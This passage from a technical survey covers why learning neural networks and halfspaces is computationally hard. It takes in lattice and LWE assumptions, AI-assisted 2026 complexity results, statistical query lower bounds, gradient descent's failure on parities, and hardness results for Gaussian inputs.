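The assumption that LWE is hard has support that the random-constraint problems lack, because by Regev's reduction, an algorithm for random LWE instances would also solve the hardest instances of certain lattice problems. In the podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2026), the cryptographer Chris Peikert explains that cryptography relies on these lattice problems being hard to approximate within factors such as n, n^1.5 or n², while known efficient algorithms guarantee only factors approaching 2^n. For n = 500 dimensions, n^1.5 is about 11,000, while 2^n has 151 digits.

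In August 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a related task, finding the lattice point closest to a given target, is NP-hard even if any point within n^(1/400) times the smallest distance is accepted. Since the late 1990s, researchers had known this only for factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. Within days, other people using AI models raised the factor to n^(1/2 − ε) for every ε > 0. NP-hardness at √n itself would have consequences that complexity theorists consider very unlikely, so such proofs will probably never reach the factors that cryptography uses. Peikert takes the result as grounds for a little more confidence that lattice problems are hard, but not as a formal guarantee.

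Claimed quantum attacks on lattice problems have a poor record. Yilei Chen presented one on LWE in April 2024, and other researchers found an error within days. Daniel Simon announced another in August 2026. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry soon proved that no repair to Simon's analysis could make the algorithm work.

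The attack that Anthropic released on November 30, 2026 is different, but it applies to *structured* lattices. In plain LWE, every list of coefficients is independently random. Practical ciphers save space by deriving several lists from one. For example, repeatedly shifting the entries of (2, 7, 11, 4) to the right and changing the sign of the one that wraps around gives (−4, 2, 7, 11), (−11, −4, 2, 7) and (−7, −11, −4, 2), so four numbers replace sixteen. A module lattice combines several such blocks, and its rank k measures how many. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical earlier attacks ignored this structure.

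*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), gives the attack's running time on a quantum computer as n^(O(log n)), where n is the block size and the rank is fixed. This is quasi-polynomial, far below exponential when n is large. But for the smallest versions of current encryption standards, the attack needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, many more than older attacks need.

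The learning results in the previous sections use plain LWE or general lattices, so this attack does not affect them. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical, and other papers in the collection strengthen their theoretical foundations. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that they are secure. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) likewise describes generic LWE as apparently unbroken. The evidence would be stronger if it were clear how thoroughly the models had been used to search for attacks, and CIRG asks AI companies to publish this kind of information.

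The learning theorems would remain true even if someone found a fast quantum algorithm for plain LWE. Such an algorithm would remove the support that comes from Regev's quantum reduction, but the learning problems would still be hard for ordinary computers if LWE were.

The weaknesses that Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI on December 5 affect some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they are unrelated to the lattice papers.

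### When "exponential" turns out to be too strong

Some of the sharpest learning bounds assume that lattice problems take exponential time, not just that they are hard. A similar assumption about 3-SAT, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), was refuted in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0. OpenAI independently found a similar result, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that a simpler refutation had appeared by late November.

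These algorithms also refute random K-SAT formulas, but not in polynomial time, so they don't contradict the assumption behind the learning results. They offer no practical speed-up either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

The refutation also has consequences for structured lattices. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an exposition written mostly by ChatGPT, encodes Ring-LWE with binary secrets as a network of constraints whose size is proportional to n for a fixed modulus and number of samples. The new algorithm reduces the exponent of the running time from order n to order n/√(log n). Without the ring structure, n equations have n² independent coefficients, and an encoding of that size would give an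 exponent of n²/√(log n), which is worse than trying every binary secret. The paper also discusses extensions to dense LWE. A slightly subexponential attack on plain LWE would weaken bounds such as those for ω(log log n) halfspaces, but it would not affect theorems that only need LWE to take superpolynomial time.

The table shows how much the main results depend on any one assumption:

| Assumption | Learning results that use it | Related results that would survive its failure |
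|---|---|---|
| LWE and general lattice problems are hard | n^ε halfspaces; with stronger assumptions, ω(log log n) halfspaces and polynomial-size DNF formulas; sharp bounds for noisy halfspaces on Gaussian inputs | ω(1) halfspaces, hidden units or DNF terms, from local generators; a weaker Gaussian bound, from noisy parities |
| Random K-SAT is hard to refute | ω(log n) DNF terms or halfspaces | ω(1) terms or halfspaces, from local generators |
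| Random K-XOR with noise is hard to recognize | noisy halfspaces on arbitrary distributions | the same conclusion, from lattice problems |
| Local pseudorandom generators exist | ω(1) halfspaces, hidden units or DNF terms | larger intersections, networks and formulas, from K-SAT or lattices |

The last three assumptions all concern random constraints, so a single new technique might refute all three. The hardness results for depth-two networks and noisy halfspaces also rest on the hardness of lattice problems, which are a different kind of problem. Those results would lose all their support only if both kinds of problem turned out to be easy.

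### Why not assume only that P ≠ NP?

NP-hardness would be a safer basis, and it is often available for learners with restricted outputs. The Unique Games Conjecture, whose proof OpenAI released in October 2026, is a powerful tool for such results. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables so that the value of either determines the other, as in x₂ = x₁ + 3 modulo 7. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, we can find one by guessing one variable's value and using the constraints to work out the rest. The conjecture concerns games in which a few constraints may fail.

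According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the proof converts 3-SAT formulas into unique games in polynomial time. For any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, a satisfiable formula becomes a game in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints, and an unsatisfiable formula becomes one in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof comes with a certificate for the proof checker Lean.

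In 2011, Ilias Diakonikolas, Ryan O'Donnell, Rocco Servedio and Yi Wu considered data on which the sign of some constant-degree polynomial is right 99% of the time. They showed that if the conjecture holds, no efficient algorithm can find a polynomial of the same degree that is right even 51% of the time. Combining their reduction with OpenAI's shows that this problem is NP-hard. But the 2017 theorem on learning noisy halfspaces with polynomials already implied this, because a halfspace is the sign of a polynomial of degree one. Both theorems apply only to learners that output a polynomial, so they do not cover neural networks or other arbitrary predictors.

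A proof from NP-hardness could rule out improper learners only if it produced unpredictable labels whenever a formula is unsatisfiable, as the proofs from random formulas do. Producing such labels requires problems that are hard on typical instances, but NP-hardness only guarantees that some instances are hard.

In 2008, Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao proved a theorem that formalizes this difficulty. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, explain that a proof using certain standard kinds of reduction would imply that the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a sequence of ever larger complexity classes that starts with P and NP, and most theorists expect it not to collapse.

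Blanc and colleagues got around the barrier by limiting the number of examples. Their class has one rule for each logical formula φ with n variables. The input is a formula and a position i. If the formula is φ, the rule outputs the ith bit of a longer string, made by applying an error-correcting code to φ's first satisfying assignment, or to a string of zeros if φ has none. For any other formula, the rule outputs 0.

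An example that contains φ identifies the target rule, so a learner with unlimited time could find the assignment by brute force. With a number of examples proportional to n, an efficient learner can read most of the encoded bits from the data. But suppose that 20 examples were enough for an efficient learner. To solve φ, we could choose 20 random positions, try all 2^20 (about a million) ways to label them and run the learner on each. If φ is satisfiable, one of these labellings is correct, and the predictor learned from it gets most of the encoded bits right. The code corrects the remaining errors, and we can check whether the decoded assignment satisfies φ.

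With O(log n) examples, the number of labellings is polynomial, so an efficient learner would give an efficient randomized algorithm for an NP-complete problem. Unless RP = NP, no such learner exists, even if it can output any predictor. Blanc and colleagues describe this as the first NP-hardness result for improperly learning rules that small circuits can compute. The class has VC dimension 1, so a constant number of examples would be enough for a learner with no time limit.

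An efficient learner for the class succeeds once it has enough data, so the result does not show hardness in the sense of the previous sections and cannot replace the cryptographic theorems about halfspaces and small networks. A sharper version, in which learning from even a small constant times n examples would take exponential time, assumed a randomized form of ETH that was refuted in October 2026. The version that assumes RP ≠ NP still holds.

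### What a fast algorithm would not explain

If somebody proved P = NP with a practical algorithm, we could efficiently find small networks that fit the data, and the hardness theorems would no longer be an obstacle to learning. But engineers train networks with gradient descent, which only follows the local slope of the loss, so we would still need to explain why it finds good predictors for photographs and text.

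A fast algorithm for LWE would not change how gradient descent behaves on the same data. Training in the SALSA experiments failed on dense secrets. Learning parities is already an example of a problem that is easy for Gaussian elimination and hard for gradient descent.

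## Which functions can gradient descent not learn?

Parities are the standard test case for the limits of gradient descent. With 100 input bits, there are 2^100 subsets whose parity could determine the label, but Gaussian elimination can find the right subset from only 110 noiseless random examples with probability above 99.9%.

A small network can represent any parity, because the answer depends only on the number s of 1s in the subset. For three bits, the formula

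max(0, s) − 2 · max(0, s − 1) + 2 · max(0, s − 2)

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give a general version that needs k + 1 hidden ReLU units for k bits. If training fails on a parity, the cause is therefore the training method, and not the size of the network or the hardness of the problem.

### Learning from averages

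In 1998, Michael Kearns introduced the *statistical query* (SQ) algorithms mentioned earlier, which receive averages instead of examples. Such an algorithm chooses a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, and receives a number within some tolerance τ of the average of φ over the data distribution, possibly the least helpful such number. For example, it can estimate how often the first bit equals the label. An efficient SQ algorithm can make only polynomially many queries, and its τ cannot be smaller than one over a polynomial, because estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples.

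Gradient descent on the average loss is an SQ algorithm, up to small errors in the gradient. If p(x) is the network's output and ℓ is the loss, the derivative with respect to the weight w_j is

∂/∂w_j E[ℓ(p(x), y)] = E[∂ℓ(p(x), y)/∂w_j],

where E denotes the average over the data. With the current weights fixed, the expression inside the brackets on the right is just a function of x and y. Its average is therefore a statistical query, once we scale it to lie between −1 and 1. One step on a network with a million weights amounts to a million queries.

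### Why the gradient barely depends on the target

If we write each bit as −1 instead of 1 and +1 instead of 0, a parity is the product of the hidden coordinates, which equals −1 when an odd number of them are −1. The product of the parities x₁x₂ and x₂x₃, for example, is x₁x₃, because x₂² = 1. On uniformly random inputs x₁x₃ is +1 exactly half the time, so the two parities agree on half of all inputs and are uncorrelated. The same is true of any two different parities, even if their subsets differ by a single bit. A learner that has found 49 of 50 hidden bits therefore still predicts no better than chance, and it can't tell from its accuracy that it is close.

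Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this observation into a bound on the gradient. Let h be the hidden parity, and let g_j(x) be the derivative of the network's output with respect to w_j. For the squared loss ½(p(x) − h(x))², the derivative with respect to w_j is

E[p(x)g_j(x)] − E[h(x)g_j(x)].

The first term is the same for every target. Only the second, the correlation between h and g_j, depends on the hidden subset. The 2^d parities behave like perpendicular axes of length 1, so the squared correlations of g_j with all of them add up to at most E[g_j(x)²], just as the squared coordinates of a vector add up to its squared length. Their average over the 2^d parities is therefore at most E[g_j(x)²]/2^d. Adding up over all the weights gives

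variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/2^d,

where G² is the sum of E[g_j(x)²] over all weights. The bound holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights, and a similar calculation covers the hinge loss. A deeper or wider network helps only if it makes G exponentially large.

The square root of the bound limits the typical size of the part of the gradient that depends on the target:

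| | 30 bits | 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Possible parities | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Target-dependent part of the gradient, as a fraction of G | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Examples needed to make the sampling error this small | about 10⁹ | about 10³⁰ |

Near 1, neighbouring floating-point numbers are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart in single precision and 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart in double precision. If the rest of the gradient has size about G, then for 100 bits the useful part is lost to rounding in single precision and is only about four times the spacing in double precision. For 30 bits, single precision is precise enough, but a batch of 1,000 examples gives the gradient a sampling error of about G/32, roughly a thousand times larger than the useful part. Reducing this error to the size of the useful part would take about as many examples as there are possible inputs.

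The same calculation limits every SQ algorithm. At most 1/τ² parities have a correlation above τ with any one query, and a single answer is valid for all the others. With τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million parities, so an algorithm would need about 10²⁴ queries to be sure of finding the right one among 2¹⁰⁰.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, several times more than necessary, on randomly chosen parities of d bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of iterations fell as d increased, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than guessing within a reasonable training time.

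The variance bound applies to one setting of the weights at a time, so it does not rule out learning by accumulating many tiny signals over a long run. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) rules this out for gradient descent with a little Gaussian noise in every step. The proof compares a run on parity labels with a run on coin-flip labels. At each step the two gradients are almost equal and the noise hides the difference, so even after many steps the two runs are almost statistically indistinguishable. A network trained on coin flips is right half the time, so a network trained on the parity is right hardly more often than that.

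For sufficiently large d, the theorem covers every network of polynomial size, any starting weights, and up to 2^(d/10) steps, which is about 10³⁰ for d = 1,000. It holds even when the noise is exponentially small. Adding noise this small to the labels would not affect Gaussian elimination, because rounding would remove it.

Gradient descent fails to learn these functions because the loss surface is nearly flat, so the gradient gives almost no direction. Bad local minima are not the cause. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* analyses networks in which the parity of all the bits remains hard to learn even though no spurious local minimum of minimal weight norm obstructs training.

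### Sparse parities and hidden progress

The bound is much weaker when the hidden subset is small. There are only 4,060 ways to choose three bits out of 30, so the target-dependent part of the gradient can be as large as G/64. There are about d^k parities of k bits out of d, and an SQ algorithm with a constant tolerance needs on the order of d^k queries to learn them, which is polynomial in d when k is constant.

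Barak, Edelman and colleagues found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that ordinary training comes close to this limit. They used inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, hidden subsets of two, three and four bits, and 15 network designs, from single neurons with unusual activation functions to depth-two ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units. They also varied the loss function, the distribution of the starting weights and the batch size (from 1 to 1,024). For every combination, SGD at some learning rate reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. Transformers and networks barely large enough to represent the parity needed batches of at least 16 examples.

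The number of steps grew roughly like d^(αk) for a small constant α, although the exponent increased on larger inputs. Neither the networks nor their starting weights favoured functions of only a few bits.

In most of these runs, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then suddenly dropped. Two results suggest that this was not a random search that eventually got lucky, although it looks like one. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first guess as on any later one, but Barak and colleagues saw no success near the start in a million runs. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights, and hardly at all on which examples the network saw.

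A single ReLU unit with all its weights equal to 1 shows what happens during the flat period. If we train it to maximize the correlation between its output and the label, the derivative for weight i is the average of the label times x_i, counting inputs on which the unit is inactive as zero. Multiplying the label by x_i removes bit i from the parity if it belongs to the hidden subset, leaving k − 1 bits, and adds it otherwise, giving k + 1 bits. The unit is active when most of the bits are +1, and this majority vote correlates more strongly with a parity of k − 1 bits than with one of k + 1 bits, as long as k is small.

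When two of the 31 input bits are hidden bits, the derivative is about 0.072 in magnitude for the two relevant weights and 0.0025 for the other 29. With four hidden bits, the values are 0.0025 and 0.0003. Each step therefore changes the relevant weights slightly more than the others, long before the predictions improve.

Barak and colleagues showed this progress by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which rose while the loss was still flat. They also proved that when continuous gradient descent trains an idealized network that multiplies k linear functions together, the error is at least 49% for almost all of the training time.

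Their theorem for depth-two ReLU networks requires special starting weights and batches of about d^k examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) uses a version of SGD that keeps only the sign of each derivative, and reduces the total number of examples to about d^(k−1), which matches the SQ bound. For 100 bits, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 10,000 examples when k = 3 but 10¹⁸ when k = 10. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), researchers conjecture that fully connected networks of bounded width and depth need at least about d^(k−1) single-example steps to learn these parities, if the distribution of their starting weights is the same in every direction.

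Gaussian elimination learns parities from clean data far faster than gradient descent does, but it fails if even a small fraction of the labels are wrong. Researchers believe that with such noise, every algorithm needs d^(Ω(k)) steps to learn k-sparse parities. In the experiments of Barak and colleagues, gradient descent still succeeded when some labels were randomly flipped, so it may not be much worse than the best possible method on noisy sparse parities.

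### A parity known in advance

Networks with standard initial weights also fail to learn the parity of all d bits once d is moderately large. The bounds so far do not explain failure on one particular parity like this, because they average over many possible targets. An SQ algorithm can learn a single known function without any queries by outputting it.

Shoshani and Shamir proved that every fixed parity of many bits is hard to learn by gradient descent. Their result applies to depth-two ReLU networks with Gaussian starting weights and slight Gaussian noise added to each step. Their loss is 0 for a network that always outputs 0 and −1 for one that computes the parity exactly. For a parity of k bits, the loss almost certainly stays within e^(−k/18) of 0 unless the number of steps or some other parameter is exponential in k.

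In this setting, the gradient for a hidden unit depends on how well the parity correlates with a halfspace that has the unit's weights. If the weights are random, the average squared correlation is less than 6e^(−k/4). Some weights, such as equal weights on all the hidden bits and 0 elsewhere, give a much larger correlation. But the gradient is so small almost everywhere that training amounts to a random walk, which is very unlikely to reach these weights.

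The constants in the theorem are loose. With 1,500 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, 10,000 steps and noise of size 0.03, the theorem applies only to parities of about 1,300 bits or more, whereas training failed at around 30 bits in the 2017 experiments. The theorem also covers only this simple loss, though Shoshani and Shamir have a similar result for a single ReLU neuron with squared loss.

Gradient descent can easily learn the full parity, the product of all the inputs x_i, when it starts from special weights. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) set every hidden weight to +1 or −1 at random. For each hidden unit, the parity equals the product of all the w_ix_i, up to a sign that does not depend on the input. This product depends only on how many of the w_ix_i are −1, so it can be determined from their sum, which is what the hidden unit receives. Each unit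 therefore has a noticeable correlation with the target from the start. With about d⁴ hidden units, one step of full gradient descent on the output weights is enough for perfect accuracy.

Abbe and colleagues proved that with Gaussian starting weights and otherwise the same algorithm, accuracy stays at the level of guessing for any polynomial number of steps. The ±1 weights still work if each is changed randomly by an amount of order 1/d, but not if the change is a sufficiently large constant. Their method extends to parities that leave out a constant number of bits, but it does not help when the numbers of included and excluded bits both grow with d, because there are too many possible subsets.

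### Networks built to imitate any algorithm

The SQ bound applies to gradients averaged over many examples. In practice, SGD uses one example or a small batch at a time, and the gradient on a single example can contain the whole example. Abbe and Sandon proved that this makes SGD universal, meaning that if any efficient algorithm learns a family of functions from a polynomial number of examples, SGD on a suitable network of polynomial size learns it almost as accurately. They construct the network and its starting weights without knowing which function in the family is the target.

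The network works like a computer: some weights are fixed and implement a circuit, while others serve as memory. The circuit arranges the derivatives so that each SGD update writes the intended value into the intended weight. If the network already predicts an example correctly, the gradient is zero and the update cannot store anything, so Abbe and Sandon use extra random bits to get around this. Such a network can learn parities by running Gaussian elimination. It cannot learn to decrypt a secure cipher, because no efficient algorithm can.

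*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows when larger batches also allow this. Let b be the batch size and ρ the precision of the gradient, whose entries lie between −1 and 1.

- If bρ < 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples.
- If bρ² is larger than a constant times log(Tp), where T is the number of steps and p the number of weights, SGD can do no more than an SQ algorithm.

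The first condition ensures that a single example has a detectable effect on the gradient. Suppose one entry of the gradient is the fraction of a batch of 20 examples that begin with the bits 011. This fraction is a multiple of 1/20, so a sufficiently precise gradient reveals the exact count. The network can lengthen the string of bits, using a new batch each time, until exactly one example matches. Other entries of the same gradient give the rest of that example, including its label.

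Under the second condition, rounding hides individual examples. A batch average typically differs from the average over the whole distribution by about 1/√b. If ρ is much larger than this, the rounded batch average is also a valid answer to a statistical query about the distribution.

With ρ = 1/256, SGD can imitate any learner for batches of up to 31 examples, but it is limited to statistical queries for batches larger than 65,536 times a logarithmic factor. Between these sizes, its power is unknown. Full-batch gradient descent can also imitate any algorithm that uses m examples, if ρ < 1/(8m).

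### Ordinary networks

Batches of a few dozen examples are common, so the SQ bound does not prove that SGD fails in practice. But the networks that the bound does not apply to contain an entire learning algorithm in their starting weights. Abbe and colleagues do not think modern deep learning works this way, and they conclude that a useful theory has to exclude such starting weights while still allowing the networks people train.

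*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves lower bounds for standard SGD, with one example per step and no added noise. The bounds cover targets that depend on only a few hidden directions in the input space, and networks with a linear first layer, which include most common architectures. Each update to a first-layer unit's weights is a multiple of the input. If the average gradient is close to zero, these updates add up to something like a random walk, and the cosine of the angle between the weights and any hidden direction stays around 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. For d = 10,000, this is about 0.01. The proof assumes that rare, very large gradients do not dominate the walk, which common techniques for stabilizing training help to ensure.

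One consequence is that SGD on depth-two networks cannot learn certain periodic functions of a hidden weighted sum in a polynomial number of steps. These functions extend parities to continuous inputs. They also resemble decryption in the LWE cipher, which fits the failure of the SALSA networks on dense secrets. (A later section covers SQ bounds for networks on Gaussian inputs.)

SQ bounds can also be too pessimistic about ordinary SGD. They allow the errors in the answers to be as misleading as possible, whereas the random errors of SGD average out over time. Barzilai and Shamir list several statistical problems where the SQ prediction is wrong for this reason, including estimating the mean of a random matrix. An SQ bound is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that gradient descent will do poorly.

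These results also depend on the distribution of the inputs. Parities are uncorrelated only when the bits are uniform and independent. Suppose each bit is +1 with probability 3/4, and the label is the product of three hidden bits. The label's correlation with each hidden bit is then 0.25, compared with 0.0625 for every other bit, so estimating these correlations from the data is enough to identify the hidden bits. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently on favourable input distributions. Learning can also become easier if the target includes simpler terms that reveal the hidden bits one at a time, or if the training data include the intermediate steps of the calculation.

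## Does the hardness disappear when inputs and weights are well behaved?

The commonest reply to the hardness proofs is that practical data look nothing like ciphertexts, so the hardness may disappear when the inputs are better behaved. Theorists usually test this reply on Gaussian inputs, with clean labels that some network produced. (With arbitrary labels, as an earlier section explained, it is hard to match even the best single halfspace on Gaussian inputs.)

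### A network that becomes easy

For one simple network, the reply is correct. Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, studied a convolutional network that cuts its input into k separate patches x₁, …, x_k and applies the same filter w to each:

f(x) = (1/k) · [max(0, w·x₁) + … + max(0, w·x_k)].

The network's only trainable weights are those in the filter. On arbitrary inputs, finding a filter with loss close to zero is NP-hard, even when some filter has zero loss. The proof adapts Blum and Rivest's encoding of set splitting. Each item becomes an input with label 1/k, and each subset that must not end up entirely in one group becomes an input with label 0. Like Blum and Rivest's theorem, this result concerns finding the weights of one particular network and does not rule out learning efficiently with other predictors.

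On Gaussian inputs, gradient descent finds the true filter w* in polynomial time. A Gaussian distribution looks the same from every direction, so the average loss depends only on the lengths of w and w* and on the angle θ between them. The relevant average for each patch x_i is

E[max(0, w·x_i) · max(0, w*·x_i)] = |w| |w*| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π.

Each step of gradient descent therefore rescales w and adds a nonnegative multiple of w*, which turns w towards w*. Besides w*, the only point with zero gradient lies exactly opposite w*, and a random start almost never leads there.

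Brutzkus and Globerson compared the two cases by labelling two sets of 800 inputs with the same filter. One set encoded a set-splitting puzzle with 40 items and 760 subsets, and the other was Gaussian. On the Gaussian data, a variant of gradient descent recovered the filter. On the puzzle data, it got stuck at a loss of 0.06, compared with about 0.1 for a network that always outputs 0.

The result depends on the architecture. If the patches overlap, gradient descent can get stuck even on Gaussian inputs. Brutzkus and Globerson prove that this happens with probability at least 1/4 for one example with a two-weight filter. In experiments with more than 1,200 filters of various sizes, at least 1 in 17 random starts led to the right filter, so fifty restarts would succeed about 95% of the time.

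### Benign inputs or benign targets alone

Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, argues that learning can remain hard when only the input distribution or only the target that labels the inputs is well behaved, at least for methods that resemble those used in practice.

For benign inputs, Shamir uses targets that are periodic functions of a hidden weighted sum, such as cos(2π w·x) with a hidden unit vector w. Suppose a learner guesses another unit vector v at an angle θ to w, with θ at most 90°. On Gaussian inputs, the correlation between the two cosines is about

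exp(−8π² sin²(θ/2)).

This is 0.5% at 30° and about three billionths at 60°. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all directions are within a few degrees of perpendicular to w, so the loss is flat almost everywhere, with a narrow pit around the solution. As with parities, the gradient carries almost no information about the target. Shamir proves this for many smooth input distributions, including mixtures of Gaussians, and notes that the loss may have no bad local minima.

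For benign targets, Shamir considers a sum of ReLU units, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. The hidden units' weight vectors can be almost any linearly independent vectors. Because an algorithm can always output one fixed target without looking at the data, Shamir considers only *linearly invariant* algorithms, whose predictions stay the same if we apply an invertible linear map to all the inputs. Plain gradient descent is not linearly invariant, but it becomes so after whitening, a common preprocessing step that makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance.

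Suppose a linearly invariant algorithm could learn the target with weights W on every input distribution. Some linear map turns data labelled by a network with other weights V into data labelled by W, on a different distribution. The algorithm succeeds on the transformed data, so by invariance it also succeeds on the original data. It can therefore learn nearly every network in the class, including intersections of halfspaces, since a clipped sum of ReLUs is 0 exactly when every w_i·x is at most 0. If intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn, then for each W the algorithm must fail on some input distribution.

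Daniely and Vardi (2020) removed the restriction to invariant algorithms in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*. They draw the weights of about log²n hidden units at random, for example from a normal or uniform distribution, then choose an input distribution that may depend on those weights. If random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute, no efficient algorithm can, for most weights, learn the network on every input distribution. So a property shared by at least 90% of random weight matrices cannot by itself make learning efficient. The same holds for convolutional networks with a random filter.

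Random weights make learning easier if the inputs' norm is not too large and a fixed error is acceptable. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (Daniely, 2023) studies target networks with weights drawn from Xavier initialization, a standard scheme for choosing starting weights. For any constant depth and any fixed error ε, a polynomial-time algorithm learns such networks on every distribution of inputs of norm √d. The algorithm works because low-degree polynomials approximate these networks well, and ordinary SGD on a ReLU network can learn those polynomials.

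The two theorems are compatible because they allow inputs of different lengths. Xavier weights are typically of size 1/√d, and at that size the hard inputs in the 2020 theorem can be longer than √d by a factor of d^c, for a small constant c. The positive result has limited relevance to practice because its targets resemble untrained networks, and a rule for recognizing cats probably doesn't resemble one. The result also requires constant depth. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) shows that random networks of sign units become exponentially harder to learn as they get deeper, and experiments with standard training methods found a similar drop in learnability.

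### Networks that are nearly uncorrelated

A small network cannot match Shamir's periodic functions exactly, because they repeat forever, but it only has to match them over the range that the inputs reach. *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Song, Vempala and colleagues, 2017) uses this to build hard targets from networks with a single hidden layer. The target adds up a secret subset of the n inputs and passes the sum through a wave made of sigmoid units. About s√n units are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where s measures how steep the sigmoids are.

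Waves over two very different subsets S and T are almost uncorrelated. If we fix the coordinates that S and T share, the remaining coordinates of S still spread its sum over many periods of the wave, so the average output is nearly the same whatever values the shared coordinates take. Knowing one wave's output therefore barely helps predict the other's. Song and colleagues conclude that statistical query (SQ) algorithms need exponentially many queries for all log-concave input distributions with independent coordinates, including Gaussian inputs and inputs uniform on an interval. In their experiments, training did no better than predicting a constant once s√n passed a threshold.

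The bound assumes that the answers to queries are no more accurate than averages over roughly s²n examples. Gradient descent with larger batches could therefore still succeed. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, closed this loophole with a family of networks that are exactly uncorrelated on Gaussian inputs. Their smallest useful example has four ReLU units:

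√2 · f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂ − x₁) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂).

The right-hand side simplifies to |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|. Changing the sign of either x₁ or x₂ swaps the two terms, so f changes sign. Suppose another network of this kind uses x₂ and x₃. Changing the sign of x₁ changes the sign of the first network's output but doesn't affect the second's, so their product changes sign. Gaussian inputs are as likely to have x₁ as −x₁, so the product averages to zero.

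In general, the network depends on an unknown subset of k coordinates and has one hidden unit for each of the 2^k patterns of signs. A network with 16 hidden units therefore uses four coordinates, which can be chosen from 1,000 inputs in about 41 billion ways, and no two of the resulting networks are correlated. With m hidden units and n inputs, gradient descent on the squared loss needs either n^(Ω(log m)) steps or gradients of comparable precision, whatever network it trains. These networks play the same role for Gaussian inputs as parities do for random bits.

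Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues independently obtained a stronger bound in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2020) by hiding a plane instead of a subset. Within the plane, 2k ReLU units point in evenly spaced directions, and their output weights alternate between +1 and −1. The alternating signs make the network uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below k, because the individual units' correlations cancel.

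Two random planes in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the cosines of the angles between them are of order 1/√d. Because all the low-degree terms are missing, the correlation between the two networks is roughly the kth power of this cosine. For eight units (k = 4) in 10,000 dimensions, it is about 10⁻⁸. Even if a small constant error is acceptable, a learner must either estimate averages to within d^(−Ω(k)), which takes d^(Ω(k)) examples, or make exponentially many queries.

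### Correlations and other queries

For networks with real-valued outputs, both 2020 bounds cover only *correlational* queries, which ask for the average of g(x) · y for some function g. Gradient descent on the squared loss needs only these queries. A general statistical query can use the label y in any way, and this freedom can make an enormous difference when the labels are real-valued and clean.

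Suppose a family contains 2^100 networks, any two of which agree only on a negligible set of inputs. A learner can ask how often the label exactly equals the output of some network in the first half of the family. The answer is either 1 or 0, so it eliminates half the candidates. A hundred such queries identify the target, however uncorrelated the networks are. Evaluating the queries would take far too long, but an SQ bound counts only the number of queries, not their computation time.

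Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes pointed out a "cheating" algorithm for such families in 2019. According to *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022), most researchers then believed that a bound for all SQ algorithms would need noise in the labels. Goel and colleagues have such a bound for classification, but their labels are random because the network's output only sets the probability that the label is +1.

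Strictly speaking, none of these bounds covers SGD. Goel and colleagues point out that an unconditional bound for SGD would prove that P ≠ NP, because SGD on a suitable network can simulate any efficient learning algorithm.

### Two hidden layers

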